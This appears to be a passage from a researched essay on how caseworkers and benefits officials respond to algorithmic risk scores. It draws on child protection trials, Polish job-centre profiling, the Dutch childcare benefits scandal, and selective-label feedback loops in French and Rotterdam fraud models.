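The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. A researcher who measured only how often the teams' decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

With the score, the teams chose different children to investigate at a given level of risk. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Among the children they did investigate, the share in whom investigators found an injury rose from about 6% to 11%. The investigators did not have the score, so they are unlikely to have simply looked harder at high-scoring children.

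Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams from piecing together a long family history, leaving them more attention for what was new in the report. The teams' notes fit this explanation. When teams had the score, their notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words related to time, such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

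The agency also had good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. It had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit might not have helped them much. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because notes are an incomplete record of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

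Black children also faced less surveillance when teams had the score. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. The direction is encouraging, but I would not put much weight on the size of the effect.

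Grimon and Mills also estimated the effect of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have been no better off than with teams who could see the score. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. In this county, human judgement reduced the disparities that the algorithm would have produced, unlike at DUO, where staff increased disparities.

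### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of similar meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The transcripts cover 207 reports from 41 meetings held soon after the county introduced its tool, and only some of the teams could see the scores. The study measures agreement and records the reasons caseworkers gave.

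Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, especially when these confirmed what they already thought, and nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view.

When a score didn't match their own judgment, caseworkers usually explained why the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or to alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's current situation. One team decided against an investigation despite a score of 19, because the agency had already looked into the old concerns they thought had raised the score.

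Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and both times, with scores of 16 and 20, the team moved towards investigating. In another discussion, caseworkers worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn their decision not to investigate. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger trial in the same county also suggested that workers became slightly more likely to investigate high-scoring families and no more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. If that is right, even officials who usually resist a score may sometimes investigate because of it.

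The researchers found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. The odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high for a family scoring 20 as for a family scoring 1. The trial by Grimon and Mills showed that a score can improve decisions even if officials don't investigate high-scoring families more often.

The score seemed to matter little in Douglas County, perhaps partly because teams looked at it after reaching an initial view and so may have treated it as a judgment of their work. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they deliberated and could use it to decide what to discuss. Douglas County's caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them, so they may have behaved differently later.

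### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool for its child protection hotline in August 2016. If a child's predicted risk of placement outside the home was 18 or more out of 20, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compares 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from afterwards.

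After the tool arrived, workers investigated 77% of the reports that met this threshold, up from 65% before they could see any score. If nothing else changed, the tool accounts for at most about 12 percentage points of the 77%, so that figure alone could overstate how much workers deferred to the score. For reports below the threshold, the investigation rate fell from 61% to 49%.

Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016, which makes it less likely that something else caused these changes. Investigations also seem to have become better targeted. The share that led the county to offer services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led it to reopen an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%.

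A technical fault then gave researchers a rare chance to see how workers respond to wrong scores. Some database searches wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. Fogliato and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. Workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, so they had ways to notice that a score was wrong.

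This evidence is weaker because the fault did not affect families at random. When the displayed score was too low, workers investigated more often than they did for families with an equivalent score that was displayed correctly. A misleadingly low score is unlikely to have caused more investigations, so the affected reports were probably more serious in ways the score didn't capture. Workers may have responded to that seriousness without suspecting an error.

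There was also a slight sign of automation bias. When the fault wrongly triggered the requirement for a supervisor's approval, workers seemed more likely to investigate, although the estimate is imprecise. They may have believed the score or wanted to avoid asking a supervisor, and either could put a family through a needless investigation.

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* reports broadly similar results from interviews with frontline public officials about how they used algorithmic tools. Most often, they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring it was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. How officials used a tool seemed to depend partly on whether they understood it, saw value in it and found that it matched their expectations. But these findings rely on officials' own accounts, and someone who defers to a tool without noticing can't report it.

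### What carries over to benefits

These studies suggest that officials do not generally follow risk scores automatically. But child protection workers had several advantages that benefits officials often lack.

The most important difference between child protection and benefits work may be whether officials have information independent of the model. A child protection team can compare the score with a fresh allegation that the model hasn't used, whereas a benefits official often starts with only the flag. If that flag is a risk score, it gives the official less to check than a data match would.

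Child protection teams saw low scores as well as high ones. A low score can reassure a team that is unsure about a family, and the apparent reduction in investigations of Black children occurred among children with low scores. Benefits officials, by contrast, mostly receive claims that the system has already flagged, so knowing about the flag can make them more suspicious of a claimant but rarely less suspicious.

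Group discussion may have helped too, since a colleague can object when someone gives a score too much weight. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals. They found some signs that larger teams reduced disparities more, but the agency did not assign team sizes at random. Many benefits officials handle claims alone, and bringing five people together for every flagged claim would be very expensive. An agency could more realistically use teams for decisions to stop a payment or allege fraud.

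Training should be easier to transfer to benefits agencies. Before the Colorado trial, workers practised on examples in which relying on the score alone would have misled them. For instance, a child with no history might get a low score, but the law still required an investigation if there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A benefits agency could use its own false positives in the same way. It would also need to teach staff how to check the evidence, a skill HMRC's temporary staff lacked when HMRC moved the employment check in its Child Benefit scheme.

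Benefits officials face different stakes from child protection workers, which could make them either more or less willing to override a flag. If a child protection team wrongly dismisses a report, a child may be seriously hurt or killed, so workers have a strong reason to investigate when in doubt. If a benefits official wrongly clears a claim, the agency usually loses money, while wrongly stopping a payment can leave the claimant unable to pay the rent. That should make benefits officials more willing to override a doubtful flag. But the agency can later discover that it lost money, while it may never learn about an eligible claimant who gave up, and this could make officials reluctant to override flags.

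The child protection studies are about whether to open an investigation, not what to conclude from it. They are most relevant to officials who choose which claims to review, as DUO's staff did. The Colorado investigators who visited families didn't know the score, so the trial can't show how it would have affected their judgment of the evidence. Michigan's review covers final decisions, and a great many false findings remained there despite human involvement.

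## Workload, targets and blame

An official can believe that a flag is wrong and still act on it, because they also have to think about the length of the queue, their manager's targets, and what will happen to them if they clear someone who turns out to be a fraudster. These pressures are different from automation bias, which concerns what officials believe or fail to check.

### How sure an official has to be

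Suppose an official has read a file and thinks the claim has a probability p of being wrong. If he sanctions a correct claim, the mistake costs him F, perhaps through a complaint or a bad conscience. If he clears a wrong claim, it costs him M, perhaps through a reprimand. The expected cost of a sanction is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of clearing the claim is p × M, so a sanction is the cheaper choice for him when

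p > F / (F + M)

If F and M are both 1, the threshold is 50%, and he simply goes with whatever is more likely.

Now suppose a flag adds 2 to the official's penalty for clearing a claim that proves wrong, because his manager can point to the warning he ignored. M rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If a flagged claim has a 40% chance of being wrong, he now stops a payment he would previously have allowed on the same evidence. The same applies to every flagged claim with a 25% to 50% chance of being wrong.

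This simplifies the model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022). A flag affects the decision in two ways. It gives the official information, which should change p, and it makes one kind of mistake worse for the official, which moves the threshold. The second effect makes officials follow the flag more often than the evidence warrants.

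Their examples are judges and doctors, but the reasons they give for unequal blame also apply to benefits. A bad outcome can trigger an audit, and a decision that went against a recommendation is harder to defend. Excessive caution often stays hidden. Nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and an agency may never hear from an eligible claimant who gave up.

Officials can also feel this pressure without a manager applying it. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and an official may treat the flag as the default and measure losses from it. If missing a fraud feels twice as bad after a warning, M doubles to 2 and the threshold falls to 33%.

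Claimants with strong evidence are fairly safe from this effect. The document in the earlier example cut a flagged claimant's risk from 30% to about 4.5%, so the extra blame would have to exceed 20 before the official sanctioned her. A claimant whose file has no useful evidence either way stays at 30%, so she loses the payment if the extra blame is only 2. McLaughlin and Spiess prove more generally that, as the penalty grows without limit, the official goes against the recommendation only when he is certain.

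### When a flag is worse than no flag

McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that advice can lead to worse decisions than no advice. Take the earlier agency, which flagged 200 of its 1,000 claims and caught 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Suppose an official reads every file, and the flagged ones fall into three groups:

- 40 look suspicious, and 24 of them are wrong.
- 110 are unclear, and 33 of them are wrong.
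- 50 look sound, and 3 of them are wrong.

If the official can't see the flags, he starts from the base rate of 10%, so even a claim with a suspicious file has only a 28% chance of being wrong, and he clears everything. If he sees the flags and faces no extra blame, he sanctions the 40 flagged claims with suspicious files. With an extra blame of 2, he also sanctions the 110 flagged claims with unclear files, because their 30% chance of being wrong is above his new threshold. The table leaves out the 800 unflagged claims because he clears them in all three situations.

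| | Correct claims sanctioned | Wrong claims cleared | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags visible | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Flags, no extra blame | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Flags, extra blame of 2 | 93 | 3 | 96 |

The information in the flag prevents 8 mistakes, but the blame attached to the flag adds 44. If the agency considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, it would have done better to hide the flags.

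This can happen only if the official has useful information that the software lacks, the cases are uncertain enough for the threshold to matter, and the extra blame is large enough to outweigh the information gained. Without extra blame, advice that the official interprets correctly never makes decisions worse on average.

McLaughlin and Spiess go further than the example and show that, in some settings, every possible rule for choosing between two recommendations does worse than giving no recommendation. This result requires that the official face extra blame for going against either one. If the official could go against one of them without extra blame, the designer could give that recommendation every time, and the official would decide as if there were no advice.

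The model assumes that the agency and the official otherwise agree about how bad each mistake is. If officials were already too lenient from the agency's point of view, some extra blame could improve their decisions. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is in a real office. The most relevant evidence it cites is a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed the risks in bail decisions.

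### The Polish employment offices

Staff in Poland's public employment offices worked under several of these pressures at once. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. It used the answers to 24 questions. Eight were filled in from existing records, and a counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and ticked the answers. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the regular programmes.

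The counsellors had the same formal power to reject the software's result as a benefits official has with a flagged claim, although their task was not fraud detection. They rarely used it: *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites a 2015 letter from the labour ministry saying that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Almost half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a less precise figure of below 4%, which may cover a different period.

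The counsellors accepted the profiles even when they distrusted the system, so automation bias alone is a poor explanation for their decisions. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local offices told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it.

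### Time per case

In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. In one short-staffed office, an interview took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. The ministry's records for December 2014 show a national average of 5.2 minutes per interview, or about 20 seconds per question. The following year, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

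Shortage of time and unequal blame do more damage together than either would alone. A hurried official knows little about a case beyond what the computer produced. In the example above, 77 of the 110 unclear claims were correct, and an hour with the bank statements might have made many of them look sound. An official with five minutes leaves them unclear and then, because of the extra blame, sanctions them.

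Time pressure pushes officials towards whichever outcome takes less work, and that isn't always following the flag. If a sanction requires a long written decision and clearing a claim requires nothing, a busy official has a reason to clear the claim. In Poland, accepting the computer's profile was the quick option. An agency can also remove the slower option, as HMRC did when it moved the employment check in its Child Benefit scheme to after the suspension.

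### Having to justify an override

Polish counsellors had to type a justification if they changed a profile, but not if they accepted it. The software also showed them a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system", and the ministry could inspect those changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

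Writing a justification costs the official something even when he turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a separate case. If every override costs d, the threshold becomes

(F − d) / (F + M)

With F and M at 1, an override cost (d) of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%, the same as an extra blame of 2. But blame for mistakes can't make an official sanction a claim that he knows is correct, because he runs no risk by clearing it. An override cost above 1 can, because the paperwork is then worse for him than wrongly sanctioning the claim.

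That would be extreme if the decision were to stop somebody's rent money, since most officials would surely type a few sentences to prevent it. It is more plausible for a counsellor with five minutes per interview and little to offer at the end. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place on any employment programme. Moving someone into a better profile often gave them only the right to apply for something they were unlikely to get.

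Written reasons are still useful. At the Dutch education agency DUO, nobody could later reproduce how staff had chosen which students to check, and a record of their reasons would have helped. The problem in Poland was that counsellors had to justify overriding the system's result but not accepting it.

### Flags without reasons

It is hard to justify disagreeing with a result without knowing what produced it. The Polish software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, combined the points using a formula it did not display, and compared the totals with fixed boundaries. The ministry refused to publish the method until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

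The ministry had tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. It estimated that the change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of unemployed people. A profile that appeared to assess one person's needs therefore also depended on how many people the ministry wanted in each group. Counsellors might have been quicker to overrule profiles if they had known this.

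An unexplained risk score is hard for a benefits official to investigate. If a data match shows wages that the claimant didn't report, the official can ask for payslips and settle the matter. But if he sees only that the claim is "high risk", he can check the rent, savings and household, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether he has looked at whatever raised the score, so no document the claimant sends can fully settle the matter.

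The difficulty arises when officials know that a case was flagged but not why. Caseworkers who review Universal Credit advances don't face this problem, because they can't tell which requests the model picked.

### Targets

A target can shift the threshold even if nobody ever criticises an official for overriding a flag. If an agency with a savings target gives officials a credit of s for every sanction, right or wrong, the threshold becomes (F − s) / (F + M). A credit of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as an override cost of 0.5. The risk is greatest if the agency counts a wrongly stopped payment as a saving until the claimant successfully appeals. A target for the number of cases closed instead rewards whichever outcome is quickest.

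Polish offices received extra money if more of the people they helped found work, and managers could pay some of it to staff as bonuses. Only in exceptional cases did the law let counsellors offer help meant for the second profile to people in the first, who had the best job prospects, and even then only some of it. Offices used this exception to improve their figures. One manager, who called the practice "picking raisins", described telling staff to choose people who were certain to complete a training course or internship.

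This evidence shows that counsellors who almost never changed the computer's profiles were willing to use their discretion elsewhere, when the rules allowed it and the office gained from it. Because the evidence is about who got help, it doesn't show that targets made counsellors accept the profiles.

### What the override rate leaves out

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, brings these influences together in a mixed-methods study of the Polish system. She argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected the conditions they work in. She identifies four groups of factors that shaped how staff supervised the algorithm, and details from the other work on the same system help to show what each might include:

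- Policy: the ministry wanted more uniform decisions, but also said that staff had the final say.
- Organisation: counsellors had heavy caseloads, bonuses to earn and supervisors to satisfy.
- Professionalism: individual counsellors differed in how far they took responsibility for the decision.
- Technology: the software hid its formula, recorded changes and demanded reasons for them.

The study can't show how much each group contributed, because every office used the same software under the same law. But AlgorithmWatch reports that in many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Scrutiny of the same tool can therefore vary widely between offices.

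The low override rate also understates how often counsellors disagreed with the software, because they could change the answers instead of the result. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was not having an address. Staff also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

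Counsellors didn't have to justify these workarounds, which triggered no warning. The workarounds were harder to challenge than an open override because the unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no procedure for appealing against the profile. By penalising open disagreement, the system may have led counsellors to hide some of theirs.

ITA's *Human in the loop*, a summary of a seminar on the study, says staff relied too much on the algorithm's advice. That is probably true of many interviews, given how short they were. But the 0.58% figure doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many profiles a careful counsellor with enough time would have changed.

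### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials who reviewed flagged claims for childcare benefits also had little room for leniency once they had found a mistake, because of how the authorities read the law.

About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority used a risk model to score their applications, partly on whether applicants were Dutch, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. In 2020 the data protection authority concluded that the benefits department had used nationality in a discriminatory way. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, Computable reported. The department had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted by January 2014, even though a second nationality had no bearing on an application.

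Amnesty International found in 2021 that the reviewers got no information about why an application had received a high score. They therefore knew that the computer had rated a family as risky, but not which detail to check.

Better explanations would not have helped much, because of the rules that applied after the flag. Parents received an advance based on their own estimate of their income. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch fraud policy, said that the law placed large financial risks on parents and had no hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules. One unclear article contributed to what he called an all-or-nothing approach, in which a small shortcoming in an application could lead to an enormous repayment. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this approach until October 2019.

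Suppose a parent received €10,000 in a year and couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share of the childcare costs. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she owed the full €10,000, whereas she might have had to repay only a few hundred euros under a proportionate rule.

If any gap in the paperwork was enough to reclaim the whole amount, the reviewer had to decide whether the file contained a gap, rather than whether the parent had committed fraud. The chance that a flagged parent had committed fraud might be 5%, while the chance that an honest parent's paperwork contained a gap might be 50%. A reviewer could therefore ignore the risk score, read the file carefully, judge the evidence correctly and still ruin an honest family. Remedies for automation bias don't address this, because the reviewer hasn't made an error of judgement.

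Reviewers also worked for an organisation under strong political pressure. In 2020 a committee of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). According to the tax publication Nextens, the committee found that parents had stood no chance for years, often because of an overheated political demand to fight fraud. It blamed the tax authority, the cabinet, parliament, two ministries and the courts.

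The committee's chair, van Dam (2020), said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the disproportionate harm. His committee's task was to find out what they knew, so its conclusions explain why the policy stayed harsh better than they explain how a reviewer decided a particular file.

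The model affected which families the tax authority checked, and the law determined how much they owed for a mistake. Because these effects multiplied each other, the harm can't be divided into a share caused by each. If the authority had picked the same number of applications at random, families would still have faced ruinous debts for small errors, but nationality would not have affected who was selected. If the law had been proportionate and the model unchanged, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but a missing receipt would have led to a much smaller debt.

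I think the size of the debts was mainly the fault of the law and of the officials and judges who read it so strictly. Many of the affected parents came to the authority's attention because investigators suspected the childcare agencies they used, not through the risk model. The authority stopped payments to whole groups of those agencies' customers.

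## How investigation results feed back into the system

When an official closes a case, the agency records a result, such as "overpaid" or "no change". It can train its next model on these results and cite them as evidence that the current one works. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* shows the outcomes of British officials' reviews going back into the algorithm.

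Claims that nobody checks leave no record of whether they were correct. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome attached to a training example. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases him. A benefits agency learns whether a claim is wrong only if an official checks it.

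*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem in one line:

Y = Z × Y*

In benefits terms, Y* is the truth about a claim (1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is correct), Z is 1 if an official checked the claim and 0 otherwise, and Y is what the agency has on record. Y equals Y* when an official checked the claim and got it right, but Y is 0 for every unchecked claim, so an undetected fraud is recorded the same way as a correct claim.

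The gap affects evaluation as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

### Two rounds of checks

Suppose an agency has two groups of 10,000 claims each, and 10% of the claims in each group are wrong. In the first year it checks 1,500 claims from group A and 500 from group B, perhaps because a manager had a hunch about group A. It picks the claims at random within each group, and officials judge them all correctly.

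| First year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims checked | 1,500 | 500 |
| Found wrong | 150 | 50 |
| Found wrong, as a share of all claims | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Found wrong, as a share of checks | 10% | 10% |

If the developers train a model on all 20,000 claims and treat the unchecked ones as correct, group A looks three times as risky. If they use only the checked claims, the groups look equally risky, which is correct.

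In the second year, the agency again has 20,000 claims with the same error rates and enough staff for 2,000 checks. If it divides the checks in proportion to the apparent risk, it again checks 1,500 claims in group A and 500 in group B, and finds another 150 and 50 wrong claims. The ratio is still three to one, but it is now based on twice as much data. If the agency instead starts with the highest scores and works down, all 2,000 checks may go to group A. Officials then find 200 more wrong claims in group A and none in group B, so the two-year totals are 350 and 50, a ratio of seven to one. A model based on the rate per check would have split the checks evenly.

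### The result from predictive policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how such a loop behaves over the long run. They modelled it as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching neighbourhood. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is the system's current estimate of the red neighbourhood's share of crime.

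If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which is not necessarily half. This value is drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 150 red and 50 black, as in the example above, the share will almost certainly end up between about 65% and 85%, however many years of data the police collect.

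If two neighbourhoods' crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends every patrol to the one with 11%. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to match each area's share of crime, a split of about 48 to 52.

Further simulations used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, building on work by Lum and Isaac. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them. When the simulation also counted crimes that residents reported, the error shrank but did not disappear.

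If a benefits agency's only aim is to find as many wrong claims as possible, its best policy is to send every check to the group with the higher error rate. But then the only honest claimants who get checked are in that group, and the agency won't notice if the other group's error rate later rises to 20%.

As a repair, Ensign and colleagues propose that if police spend 90% of their days in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. Survey statisticians get the same effect by dividing each count by the chance of selection. In the benefits example, officials found 150 wrong claims by checking 15% of group A and 50 by checking 5% of group B, so 150 / 0.15 and 50 / 0.05 both give 1,000 wrong claims. In the Oakland simulations, the repaired system settled around the correct split.

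### Why rates per check can still mislead

The repair worked in the example because the agency chose claims at random within each group. If it had instead picked the 500 claims in group B based on strong tips and found 150 (30%) to be wrong, the rate per check would have made group B look three times as risky as group A, although the true rates are equal.

Officials may also check some claims more thoroughly than others. Suppose 10% of the claims checked in each of two groups are wrong. Inspectors visit people in group A at home and find 80% of the errors, while officials check group B's paperwork and find 40%. In 1,500 checks of group A, they find 120 of the 150 wrong claims, or 8% of checks. In 500 checks of group B, they find 20 of the 50 wrong claims, or 4%. Group A then looks twice as risky as group B. Dividing each count by the chance of selection doesn't correct this, because it gives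 800 wrong claims in group A and 400 in group B. Ensign and colleagues warn that their repair may fail if discoveries don't track the true rate.

Using errors per check, rather than error counts, can correct a model's overestimates over time. If the model overestimates a group's error rate, the agency checks more of that group's claims, officials find fewer errors than predicted, and the next estimate comes down. But the agency hardly checks a group whose error rate the model underestimates, so that mistake goes uncorrected and can last indefinitely.

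Statisticians can adjust for non-random selection, but the standard methods require, among other things, that the choice of which claims to check be unrelated to which are wrong among claims with the same recorded details. An official who checks a claim because of an unrecorded phone call breaks this condition. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes both the model's predictions and its evaluation unreliable.

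Weighting also requires every kind of claim to have some chance of being checked. A checked claim that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection can stand in for 100 similar claims, but weighting can't make up for claims that had no chance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this condition is rarely reasonable to assume, because some cases look so clear to the people choosing that they never select them. An agency that checks only claims above a cut-off doesn't meet the condition, because claims below the cut-off have no chance of being checked.

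*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated the effect of missing outcomes for child protection hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to look into a call. Every method that learned from outcomes performed worse than it did with complete data. The paper's own method, which also draws on workers' judgement, did best in most cases. Benefits agencies would find this method harder to adopt because no official has looked at most unflagged claims, whereas a hotline worker hears every call.

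### Rotterdam: training on past investigations

The Dutch city of Rotterdam scored everyone on welfare with a model trained on the kind of data that causes these problems, the records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated. The consulting firm Accenture developed the first version, which the city began using in 2017, and Rotterdam later took over the work.

In 2021 Rotterdam's court of audit warned that the city's model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. WIRED and Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and its training data. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a person's score.

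These findings show that the model scored groups differently, but not how much of the difference came from feedback. Parents may have scored higher because their claims contained more errors, or because investigators had chosen to check unusually suspicious parents. The training data can't settle this because they cover only people the city investigated. To find out, Rotterdam would have needed to check some of the others at random.

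### France: training on random checks

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, pays 13.8 million households a month through its local offices. In January 2026, those offices began using a new model to help choose which files to check. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), developers trained the model on 12,000 files from the agency's yearly random checks, covering October 2021 to March 2023. It estimates the probability that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. Of the random files, 18% had an overpayment of this kind.

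Cnaf then freezes the model for several years, so the results of later checks don't change it. It also excludes a household's earlier checks and disputes from the model, so a past investigation can't directly raise the household's score. These choices limit the feedback loop about as much as an agency can while still using a model.

However, a frozen model can become outdated. The previous model, designed in 2018, used data from October 2015 to March 2017 and stayed in use until January 2026, so its data predated reforms to an in-work benefit in 2019 and to housing aid in 2021. The new model already faces a similar problem, because France has since started filling in people's income declarations automatically, which should prevent many of the kinds of errors found in the training data. Cnaf built a second version to try to adjust for this change, but had to estimate its effect from files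 that predate it.

Training the model on random checks also doesn't determine which errors it should look for. Cnaf targets overpayments, although a quarter of the money its checks correct is owed to claimants. It justifies this with figures from the random checks, which show that after two years 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a sensible reason to put overpayments first, but underpaid households still have to rely on checks designed to find overpayments.

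Training the model on randomly selected files does not spread the checks evenly either. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, reports large, long overpayments in 31% of single-parent families' files, against 18% of files overall. These families accounted for 27% of all such overpayments, which implies that they make up about 16% of households. Yet they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the 2018 model.

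The new model only slightly changed the share of single parents among the top 5% of scores, which was 43% under the 2018 model and is 43% or 40% under the new one, depending on the version. A ranking can concentrate checks on a group even when the training data are sound, because people with several risk factors tend to get the highest scores. The working group expected around 50% of checks to fall on single parents if offices checked the highest-scoring 1% of households, and 40–43% if they checked the top 5%. If offices chose households at random, the share would be about 16%, but more checks would find nothing.

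### The French court case

In October 2024, 15 organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decision that left the scoring algorithm in use. Ten more joined in January 2026. The written phase was due to close at the end of that month, with a hearing expected in the spring. The group's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that an internal Cnaf study from 2025 recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects, and calls on the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

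The decision under challenge concerns the 2018 model, so a ruling against that model would not automatically decide whether an agency may use one trained on random checks. The argument about single parents could apply to both, however. In a later submission, La Quadrature du Net said it had asked Cnaf for the 2018 model on 28 January 2026 and was still waiting for an answer. Cnaf had published the new model's source code two weeks before that request.

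### How a hit rate can overstate performance

An agency's hit rate depends on what it counts as a hit. In 2024, 7% of the checks that Cnaf's model prompted ended in a finding of fraud. The share that found any overpayment would be higher, since most errors aren't deliberate. If an agency calls its model a fraud detector but counts every small mistake as a hit, the model will look much better at finding fraud than it is.

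Comparisons between types of check can also make a model look more effective than it is. Cnaf's model accounted for fewer than 1% of all checks in 2024 but 26% of the frauds detected. But 92% of all checks were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies. The model accounted for 6.5% of the checks that staff carried out, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026).

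Those checks were also unusually thorough. Cnaf's figures imply that between a quarter and a third of them took place on site, usually with inspectors with special powers, compared with under 4% of all checks by staff. Some of the frauds credited to the model may therefore have been found because an inspector was sent.

Totals of detected fraud are even harder to interpret. Cnaf presented a rise from €449.2 million in 2024 to €508.8 million in 2025 as improved results. Better targeting would produce such a rise, but so would more fraud or a few very large cases.

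A hit rate also depends on officials' findings, which can be wrong. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Officials catch 90 of these but also rule against 60 people whose claims are correct, perhaps because they couldn't find a document. The agency records 150 hits, a rate of 15%, although only 10% of the flagged claims were wrong. If it then trains a new model on those results, 40% of the claims labelled wrong will be correct, and the model will tend to flag people who struggle with paperwork. HMRC would run this risk if it trained a model on its Child Benefit results, because it counts people who never replied as ineligible.

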